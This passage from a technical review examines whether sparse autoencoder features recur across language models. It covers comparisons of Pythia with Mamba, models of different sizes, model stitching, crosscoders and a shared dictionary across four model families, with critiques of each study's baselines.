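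*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on the same inputs. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable activations. In one existing design that Choi and colleagues tested on the vision model CLIP, matched latents had an average cosine of 0.69, but their activations had an average correlation of only 0.28. Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by their decoder vectors alone, so their figures don't rule out similar disagreement. This is probably a small problem for stable latents, because Lim and colleagues measured close agreement for those, but they didn't check latents that recur in only some runs.

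## A Transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured the mismatch in stages to separate the effect of unstable autoencoders from real differences between models. It compared two sets of autoencoders on one model, then two training runs of one architecture, then two architectures. This separates the sources of mismatch better than any other experiment covered so far.

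The two models were Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Both split text into tokens the same way, and their developers trained both on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so differences between the models can't come from the choice of training text.

### How Mamba carries information along a text

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, and its attention heads retrieve information from those records. Gu and Dao, who introduced the Mamba architecture in *Mamba* (2023), replaced the records with a state, a set of numbers whose size stays fixed however long the text is. At each token i, a Mamba layer updates its state h:

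hᵢ = F(cᵢ)·hᵢ₋₁ + G(cᵢ)

F determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and G determines what it adds. Both depend on c, so the layer can store a name and ignore a comma. The layer computes c with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. It then computes its output from the state and adds that output to the residual stream. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length. But everything the model will need later has to fit into the state.

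This difference is large enough that one might expect Mamba to learn different features. It also rules out a direct comparison of neurons, because Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. But both models have a residual stream with 768 dimensions, and researchers can train the same kind of autoencoder on each.

### Two reference comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained a standard ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, since each Mamba layer does the work of both attention and an MLP. They ran both models on one million tokens from SlimPajama, another public dataset. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest Pearson correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer.

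To interpret the result, they repeated the search with two other sets of latents in place of Mamba's:

- Latents from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, trained from another seed. Any mismatch here comes from the autoencoders.
- Latents from another Pythia-160M, trained from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. This adds the effect of retraining the model.

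The average best correlation was 0.806 for the second set of autoencoders, 0.725 for the other Pythia and 0.681 for Mamba. For autoencoders with random weights and the same sparsity, it was below about 0.2. The best matches with Mamba were therefore far better than chance and only a little worse than those with the other Pythia.

The correlations varied widely around this average. Over 55 percent of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.7 with some Mamba latent, and over a quarter had one above 0.95. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's neurons with the nearest equivalent in Mamba, fewer than 15 percent had a correlation above 0.4, which fits the low counts for neurons in GPT-2.

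Wang and colleagues also compared each latent's score against Mamba with its score against the other Pythia. The two scores were within 0.05 for more than 60 percent of latents, and they conclude that these features carry over between architectures. That conclusion is too generous, because a latent that matches badly in both models also has two similar scores.

### Splitting the gap

The average for Mamba falls 0.319 short of a perfect correlation. The reference comparisons divide this gap into three parts:

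| What changes | Calculation | Share of the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | 1 − 0.806 = 0.194 | 61 |
| Model seed | 0.806 − 0.725 = 0.081 | 25 |
| Architecture | 0.725 − 0.681 = 0.044 | 14 |

By this estimate, well over half of the apparent difference between a transformer and a Mamba model would also appear between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Replacing attention with a recurrent state adds less difference than retraining the same transformer does.

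The split is only rough, because correlations don't add. If X has a correlation of 0.8 with Y, and Y has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, the correlation between X and Z can be anything from 0.28 to 1. Other ways of dividing the gap are just as defensible. Squaring the three averages first gives shares of 65, 23 and 12 percent, and taking their logarithms gives 56, 28 and 16 percent, so the order stays the same.

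Best-match scores are also biased upward, as the random autoencoders show. The bias is larger in the Mamba comparison because each Pythia latent has 589,824 candidate matches across Mamba's 24 autoencoders, twice as many as in the other Pythia. This probably makes the architecture look slightly less important than it is.

A more serious problem appears when the search starts from Mamba's latents and looks for matches in Pythia. The average is then 0.74, which is higher than the average between the two Pythia models in either direction, as if changing the architecture improved the match. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger proportion of Mamba's latents are simple, and simple latents match well in any comparison. The right baseline for this direction would be a second Mamba run, which they didn't include.

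Models that would allow a better split are now available. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) came with six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, all trained on the same text. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, which would show how much the figure of 0.725 depends on which two runs are compared.

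### Depth and complexity

Latents mostly match at the same relative depth. Layer l of Pythia generally corresponds to layer 2l of Mamba, so the best match for a latent in Pythia's layer 4 is most likely to be around Mamba's layer 8. The search covered every layer, so this pattern is not built into the procedure and is good evidence that the two models build up their features in a similar order. The main exception is Pythia's last layer, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder was worse. The early layers also depart slightly from the 2-to-1 ratio, with Mamba's first seven layers tending to match Pythia's first three.

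Match quality falls with depth, apparently because latents in later layers respond to more complex things. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity from 1 (a single token) to 4 (varied contexts with a common theme). Simpler latents had higher correlations, both with Mamba and with the other Pythia model. The ratings are crude, however, and accounted for only 29 percent of the variance in human ratings of 64 latents.

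A pair of latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. In another pair, with a correlation of only 0.355, the Pythia latent responded to kinds of intellectual work, such as hymns and treatises, and the Mamba latent responded to words for books, videos and events. Most latents whose best correlation was below 0.2 had no discernible pattern.

A moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence that two models have different concepts, because two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Wang and colleagues say this kept them from identifying any feature specific to one architecture, but they did not rule out that such features exist.

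The highest correlations may overstate what the two models learned in common. They belong mostly to latents for single tokens, and Heap and colleagues also found such latents in transformers with random weights. Some of the quarter of latents with correlations above 0.95 might therefore match even in untrained models. The random baseline doesn't rule this out, because Wang and colleagues randomised the autoencoder but kept the trained model. Comparing an untrained Pythia with an untrained Mamba would be a better control.

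### Larger models and other autoencoders

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison under several other conditions. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap that appears when the architecture changes, calculated as before.

| Condition | Second autoencoder | Other Pythia | Mamba | Architecture's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 14 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 11 |
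| TopK autoencoders | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 10 |
| Code from GitHub instead of SlimPajama | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 15 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 26 |

The three comparisons rank in the same order in every row. TopK autoencoders agree less with each other even when trained on the same model, as Paulo and Belrose would predict, and this lowers all three averages. The lower Mamba figure in the TopK row is therefore not evidence that the models are less alike.

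In the larger models, all the correlations are higher, but the architecture's share nearly doubles. This may not be a real trend, because the other Pythia in that row was Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release of the same model, and the two releases may differ by less or more than two seeds would. Still, the 14 percent figure shouldn't be applied to models of other sizes.

The evidence for universality is weaker for a third architecture, RWKV-169M, which combines elements of recurrent networks and transformers. Pythia's latents had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, while RWKV's latents had an average of 0.49 with Pythia's. Wang and colleagues present this as further support for universality, but 0.49 is a good deal lower than anything in the table. Without a second set of autoencoders trained on RWKV, it's unclear whether its features are more unusual or its autoencoders are less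 stable.

A later comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), reports far more agreement. It matched Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M and classed 99.98 percent of Mamba's latents as aligned. Each pair's score was the number of tokens on which both latents were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. The best scores all lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers set the alignment threshold at 0.35 after seeing this range.

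Two latents that are each active on 1,000 tokens pass that threshold if they are both active on about 520 of them. Very common latents can pass by chance, since two unrelated ones that are each active on 55 percent of tokens would score about 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no null baseline, so their 99.98 percent is weak evidence of how many features the models share.

### Copying a repeated sequence

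Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models carry out induction, a well-understood computation. If a text contains "Harry Potter was" and later "Harry", a language model will usually predict "Potter" next, even if the name did not appear in its training data.

A transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers. At "Potter", one head copies information about the previous token, so that position records that "Harry" came before it. At the second "Harry", an induction head uses this record to find that position and raises the score of "Potter".

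To find Mamba's method, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on an altered text, in which a different token followed the first "Harry", and inserted selected activations from that run into a run on the original text. If the score of "Potter" falls, the inserted part carries information that the prediction needs. They worked backwards from the prediction, using 128 random sequences for each condition:

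1. They replaced the state of one layer at a time, just before the second "Harry". In layer 17, this lowered the score of the right token by 8 to 10 points, which divides its odds against a token with an unchanged score by at least 3,000. No other layer had an effect much larger than 2.
2. They replaced what layer 17 wrote to its state at each position. At "Potter" this made almost no difference. At "was", the next token, it lowered the score by 9 to 17 points.
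3. They replaced the inputs to the short convolution at "was". The inputs from "Harry" and from "Potter" both mattered.

Mamba therefore uses the same algorithm as the Transformer but implements it differently. Both models link each token to the one before it, store the link, and retrieve it when the earlier token recurs. The Transformer does this with two attention heads, while Mamba uses a convolution and a state within one layer and stores the link one position late.

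The layer could write the link at "Potter" without the delay, because the convolution already has access to both tokens there. Yet the same delay appears in other Mamba models. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that a convolution in Mamba-370M moves people's names forward by one position. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models to recall which value followed a given key. Of the ten models that made real progress, nine stored the pair at the next key, one token after the value. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why this happens.

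Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba can learn the transformer's method. On a task where keys and values need not be adjacent, models without the convolutions learned to store the link at the value itself and retrieve it in a later layer. Which method a model learns therefore seems to depend on its components and the task's requirements, rather than on a general inability of recurrent models to do what attention does.

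### If the training text were different

Wang and colleagues varied the text they used to compare the models but not the text used to train them, so the two architectures may agree mainly because they learned from the same documents.

In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues tested how architecture and training data affect one narrow kind of feature. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then checked whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its token embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, scored 77 with the same training method. When the researchers swapped the numbers in each passage for those from another passage, the transformer's score fell to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, the score fell to chance.

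Disturbing the data therefore did far more damage than replacing the transformer with Mamba-2. But an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored near chance on the undisturbed text until Fu and colleagues added residual connections. Some architectural differences evidently matter, and Mamba may be close to a transformer in those respects. Scrambling numbers is also a much harsher change than switching to another collection of ordinary text, where numbers would still make sense.

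*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) varied the overlap between training sets from none to complete. Pairs of models that shared more training data generally had more similar representations, including pairs of small language models. But the paper compared only models of the same architecture, and in this experiment even training sets with no documents in common came from the same source.

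Much of the agreement between Pythia and Mamba would probably remain if both were trained on a different broad collection of English text. The latents that match best respond to common words, punctuation and stock phrases, which are frequent in any such collection. Agreement on features for specialised subjects is less certain to remain, because a model is unlikely to learn features for a subject that its training text barely mentions. Testing this would require training both architectures on each of two different collections and matching the latents of all four models.

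## Models of different sizes in the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families

Models of different sizes usually have residual streams with different numbers of dimensions (512 in Pythia-70M, 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B), whereas Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have the same number. Gurnee and colleagues found that a smaller percentage of neurons recurred across seeds in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but they did not compare neurons between the two sizes.

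Lan and colleagues compared models of different sizes in a paper they revised in May 2025. They accept that two dictionaries may contain different latents, but hypothesize that the latents still have similar relations to one another, so that a rotation or similar transformation would turn one arrangement into the other. If the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model and both far from "Tuesday", the same should hold in the other model.

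### Pairing latents and comparing their arrangement

The method has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and correlate the activations of every latent in one with every latent in the other.
2. Pair each latent with its most correlated counterpart.
3. Drop latents whose five most activating tokens include punctuation, a space, a line break or padding, and keep only pairs that have at least one of their top tokens in common.
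4. Remove cases where several latents have the same partner, which leaves one-to-one pairs.
5. Put the decoder vectors of the n remaining pairs into two matrices, X and Y, with partners in the same row, and compare the geometry of the two.

For the last step they used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well two spaces line up after linear maps. It first reduces each matrix to the k directions along which its rows vary most, giving Xₖ and Yₖ. It then looks for weights a and b that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs:

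ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xₖa, Yₖb)

It repeats this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the results:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. For every two latents i and j, it computes the distance between their decoder vectors in each model:

D_X(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and D_Y(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

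The score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, or the ordinary correlation between their ranks. It is 1 if the distances have the same order in both models.

Rotating a model's axes changes neither measure. RSA is stricter because stretching one axis changes the distances between points, while canonical correlation analysis can undo the stretch. As a null baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and recomputed both scores.

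### Scores for whole layers and for groups of concepts

SVCCA similarity between layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairing. RSA similarity was lower, at 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. Middle layers were generally the most similar. In the Pythia comparison, layers 1 to 3 of the 70M model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 160M model, and similarity for the very first layers was never significantly above chance.

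Gemma-1 2B and Gemma-2 2B showed a similar pattern, but they differ mainly in generation rather than size. The Llama comparison also used models of equal size, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave an SVCCA of 0.3 at layer 25.

Nearly all the layer pairs beat random pairing with p-values of 0.01 or less, but with several thousand feature pairs, even a correlation of 0.05 would meet that threshold. A more useful comparison for RSA is Gemma-1 2B against its own instruction-tuned version, which scored just 0.25. Next to that, 0.195 between two sizes is not especially low.

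Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents whose top tokens included words from a list, such as country names. The table gives the SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1 2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2 2B.

| Group | Pythia pairs | Pythia score | Shuffled | Gemma pairs | Gemma score | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
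| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Only the country group in the Gemma comparison failed the significance test (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the two models arrange countries differently, because the test has little power with 21 pairs and the score was still more than twice the shuffled average. The groups also fit their labels only loosely. The most common words in Pythia-70M's emotion group were "pain" and "free".

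RSA scores for the Pythia groups were mostly between 0.09 and 0.46, but reached 0.76 for the names of months. Scores can be higher still when researchers know in advance which concepts correspond. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange a set of emotions, and found a correlation of 0.919 between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the highest for any two models it tested. But Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning the 8B one, so this result is weak evidence about separately trained models.

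### A selected minority of latents

The filters typically kept about 20 percent of pairs (roughly 10 to 30 percent), but only 7 percent for Llama. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, they kept 4,796 of 32,768 possible pairs (15 percent). The high SVCCA scores apply only to the pairs that were kept, not to the dictionaries as a whole.

The percentages also don't measure the fraction of features that the models share, because the filtering kept pairs with a correlation as low as 0.1 and removed pairs of latents that both responded perfectly to commas.

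Lan and colleagues defend the filters by arguing that latents for punctuation often pair up wrongly. In an experiment that supports this, they trained two autoencoders with different seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Removing latents for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven other tokens, chosen at random, did not change it. Requiring a common top token is harder to defend, because it selects pairs that already agree.

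The pairing used only 30,000 tokens of text for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in the Gemma sample, and two unrelated latents that were each active once, on the same token, would correlate perfectly. Tripling the sample for Pythia gave similar scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

The models in each pair shared a tokenizer and came from the same developer. Google also trained both Gemma-2 models to imitate a larger model's predictions, which may have made them more alike than two independent models would be.

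It is hard to say how much of the remaining dissimilarity comes from the autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer, compared with 0.70 between two Gemma models. But Lan and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia autoencoders were trained on about 8 billion, and the filters kept 2 to 4 percent of pairs in most comparisons that used their autoencoders. The 0.376 figure therefore can't serve as a baseline for the main results.

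The shuffled scores in the table also raise doubts about what SVCCA measured here, because they are close to what it would give if it kept only one direction per model. In that case, shuffling n pairs would give an average score of about 0.80/√n, which is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.16 for 24. With two directions, the averages would be about 0.08 and 0.23. The reported values are 0.05 and 0.15, and the rest of the table fits the formula to within about 0.02.

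Lan and colleagues describe the score as an average over several directions, but their baselines suggest that it may reflect only the main axis of each dictionary. If so, a score of 0.70 means that the latents' positions along the main axis of one dictionary correlate with their partners' positions along the main axis of the other. This similarity is real but much narrower than a match between whole spaces, which would help explain why RSA was so much lower. It would also explain why removing latents that shared a partner raised one Pythia score from 0.03 to 0.35, since a few unusual latents can change which axis is the main one.

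### A random rotation between training runs

McCann, an independent researcher, argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) that separately trained transformers of the same size and architecture differ by a random rotation of the residual stream. McCann tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M and on a toy bracket-tracking transformer with about 104,000 parameters.

An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed failed on the others. Its explained variance was negative in most layers, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then computed the rotation R that brings one model's activations A closest to the other's activations B:

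R = the rotation that minimises ‖AR − B‖

After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. R looked like a random rotation. Its distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32.

Unrelated axes are expected, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. McCann's LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* makes a stronger claim in its title, that the features are the same once the rotation is undone. The evidence for this is much weaker, since even after rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of latents, depending on the layer, had activations that correlated above 0.5 between seeds.

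Good reconstruction isn't conclusive either. On the toy model, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct almost anything with the right overall spread, which the rotation provides.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, decoder vectors from different Pythia seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. For 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same weights and didn't move far from them, in which case the high cosines have nothing to do with the language models. The post also attributes this kind of evidence to Lan and colleagues, but they paired latents by activation and used measures that ignore rotation.

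### Carrying directions over with a linear map

A rotation can't relate spaces with different numbers of dimensions, but a more general linear map can. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted two maps for each pair of models, one from the small model's residual stream to the large one's and one back. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained the maps to minimise the error in predicting the other model's activations, plus a penalty if the two maps failed to undo each other.

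Stitching means running text through the early layers of one model, mapping the resulting activations into a second model's activation space, and running them through the second model's later layers. The table shows next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
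| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The later layers of GPT-2 medium can work from a smaller GPT-2 model's activations almost as well as the smaller model's own later layers can. In Gemma, passing activations from the small model to the large one worked much worse than using either model alone.

Chen and colleagues then transferred whole autoencoders from the small model to the large one. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's autoencoder, and mapped the output back. The transferred autoencoders left 39 to 52 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 21 percent on their original models. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an autoencoder from a 512-dimensional space can reach at most 512 of the larger model's dimensions. The autoencoders were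 more useful as starting points for further training, where they saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation needed to explain about 90 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M.

Single directions often transferred better. The researchers computed steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, to make Gemma answer English prompts in other languages. In the 9B model, a German vector from the 2B model produced German 83 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the 9B model's own vector. But the figures were 31 and 79 percent for Swedish, and 4 and 87 percent for Greek.

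The 2B model's own Greek vector worked 85 percent of the time, so both models have a usable direction for Greek, and the transfer failed because the map doesn't connect them. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on general web text, and languages that were more common in that text transferred better. A transferred vector can also work better than a model's own. For French, the transferred vector succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for the 9B model's own vector.

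Sadeghi and Becker (2026) extended this to larger models and other families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted linear maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using text unrelated to the concepts they tested. Directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance accuracy when mapped to another model. Directions for steering kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though most of these were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

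*VERS* (2026) found that a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in Qwen3-1.7B also does so in larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters. Full activations transferred less well. A system that describes activations in words and reconstructs them from the description recovered 63 percent of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33 to 39 percent in two larger ones.

### Whether larger models contain the features of smaller ones

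If larger models learn everything smaller ones do and more, almost every latent in the small model should have a counterpart in the large one, but many latents in the large model should have no counterpart in the small one. None of these experiments measures that asymmetry directly, and the one-to-one filter that Lan and colleagues used would hide it.

Chen and colleagues found that mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and straight back raised the small model's loss by less than 1 percent. The opposite round trip raised the large model's loss by 1.4 to 13 percent. These results are consistent with the large model containing the small model's features, but they don't establish it. The small model's activations never pass through the large model's layers, and a map from 512 dimensions to 768 and back can be lossless even if the two models have no features in common.

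The last column of the stitching table is a better test of whether the large model contains the small model's features. If the large model's activations linearly encoded everything the small model's later layers use, finishing the computation in the small model would not raise the loss. It raised the loss by 8 to 17 percent. This is evidence against complete containment at the layers tested, but it isn't decisive, because the large model may compute some of the missing features at a different depth.

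Larger models seem to have more features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained autoencoders on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and found more interpretable latents in the larger ones, though it also allowed more latents to be active in wider models. A higher count could mean that larger models keep all of the smaller models' features and add others, or that they replace some of those features with finer ones.

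Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the mechanisms for grammar and structure stay similar. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure, then classed a GPT-2 latent as structural if it was active on every version and as semantic otherwise. Structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly.

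*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that an autoencoder recovers features in order of how common they are, so a larger dictionary contains the features of a smaller one and adds less common ones. Experiments with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents supported this, as many features of the small dictionaries appeared in all the larger ones. They varied the size of the dictionary but not of the language model, so it remains open whether larger models add features in the same way.

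## One dictionary trained on four model families

Separately trained dictionaries match only partly, even when both come from the same model, so it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from the models or the autoencoders. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one autoencoder on several models at once, so that each latent has a counterpart in every model. But the training objective then favors shared latents, so a high shared fraction may be partly a result of the objective.

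### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads several sets of activations at once, from different layers or different models, and describes them all with one set of latents. For two models A and B reading the same text, the latent activations are

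f = ReLU(E_A·x_A + E_B·x_B + b)

and each model has its own decoder:

x̂_A = D_A·f + c_A, x̂_B = D_B·f + c_B

Each latent therefore has one activation and a direction in each model's activation space. If its direction in B has a length close to zero, the latent is specific to A.

The penalty on latent i is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. At an activation of 1, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate latents have a penalty of 1 each, so the total penalty is the same either way. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated into one, the shared latent's penalty would be only √2. Even with the sum, sharing has some advantage because it frees a place in the dictionary for another latent.

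Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. About 99 percent of the latents were shared, which is unsurprising because the two models have most of their training in common. They trained another crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share latents, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models. The researchers called these results very preliminary.

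A crosscoder adds up the contributions of all the models before it computes any activation, so it can't show whether model B's contribution alone would activate the same latents as model A's.

### Separate encoders for vision models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each of three vision models its own encoder and decoder. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify photographs, which all have different training objectives. At each training step, they picked one model at random and encoded its activations into 6,144 shared latents. Every decoder then had to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code.

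Over 1,000 of the latents were active about equally often in all three models. This is a weak test, because a latent could be active on 500 image patches in each model without any patch in common. On a stricter measure, 27 percent of the average latent's activations in DINOv2 coincided with activations of the same latent in both other models, compared with 33 percent in ViT and 34 percent in SigLIP.

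The researchers also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model and paired its latents with the universal ones. Only 38 percent of the universal latents for ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model also differ in some of the latents they learn, and the study's baseline was a set of random vectors, so universal training may explain little of the low match rates. The researchers acknowledge that their objective selects for concepts that all the models represent well.

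### Lining up four tokenizers

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models differ more than Pythia and Mamba do, because each developer chose its own training text and tokenizer. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, and described the residual stream at about 85 percent of each model's depth.

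Different tokenizers can split the same text at different points. One might keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". To align the tokens, Ognev and colleagues moved through the text with all four tokenizers at once. Whenever the next tokens didn't contain the same text, they extended whichever stretch was shortest, one token at a time, until all four stretches matched. They then kept each model's activations at the last token of its stretch, because by then the model had processed the whole stretch. In the example, they would compare the first model's activations at "1989" with the second model's at "9".

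In 93 percent of cases, the next single token already matched across all four models. The procedure failed almost only on non-Latin scripts and very long numbers, which were rare in the study's 4 million positions of English web text.

### Choosing latents together and alone

Each model has its own encoder of the usual form, which gives every latent a value. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each model's list of values by its length, and add up the four lists.
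2. Keep the 128 latents with the highest totals. All four models must use these latents, but each keeps its own values for them.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from its own values.
4. Reconstruct each model's activations from every other model's values, after rescaling them to the right overall size.

If e(m → n) is the error when the code from model m reconstructs the activations of model n, the loss is

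L = (1/4)·Σ e(m → m) + (1/12)·Σ e(m → n)

plus a small term that revives unused latents. The left-hand sum covers the four models and the right-hand sum covers the twelve ordered pairs of different models.

The division in step 1 matters because activations in some of these models are about a thousand times larger than in others. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93 percent of the combined total and effectively determined the latents for all the models.

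Half of the time, the procedure skips the combined total and selects the latents for all four models using one model chosen at random. This trains each encoder to work alone, so that researchers can study one model without the others. When latents were selected using Gemma alone, an early version of the dictionary without this step explained 16 percent of Gemma's variance, compared with 73 percent for a version that included it. *SPARC* (2025), the closest earlier method, also selected the same latents for every model and used a loss for reconstructing one model from another, but it lacked this step. When Ognev and colleagues trained it on the same four models, it explained only 25 percent of Gemma's variance with latents selected using Gemma alone.

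### How well one code serves four models

The table compares the shared dictionary with dedicated ones, each trained on a single model. The figures are fractions of variance explained.

| Code | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dictionary | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| Shared, model selects alone | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
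| Shared, models select together | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| Shared, values from another model | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.749 |

The shared dictionary explains 96.6 percent as much variance as the dedicated ones. The result in the last row is impressive but somewhat overstated, because the model being reconstructed still influenced which latents were chosen, and the rescaling used the size of that model's own values.

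A cleaner test removes both advantages. Ognev and colleagues let one model alone select the features, decoded its code into a second model's activation space with a fixed scale, and ran the rest of the second model on the result. On a scale where 0 is performance with average activations and 100 is normal performance, the second model's next-token prediction scored 94 on average, compared with 95 to 97 when it used its own code. The first model's code disturbed the predicted probabilities about twice as much as the second model's own code, so it lost some detail that has little effect on average prediction performance.

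### Latents that all four models use

To count the latents the models share, the researchers ran each encoder alone on 100,000 positions and counted a latent as used if it was active on at least 0.1 percent of them.

| Used by | Latents | Share of those in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four models | 10,776 | 79 |
| Two or three models | 1,650 | 12 |
| One model | 1,144 | 8 |
| No model often enough | 19,190 | – |

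The shared fraction is therefore 79 percent among fairly common latents, but these latents make up only 41 percent of the dictionary. Many latents in the one-model row are borderline cases, and further tests left just 24 that clearly respond in only one model.

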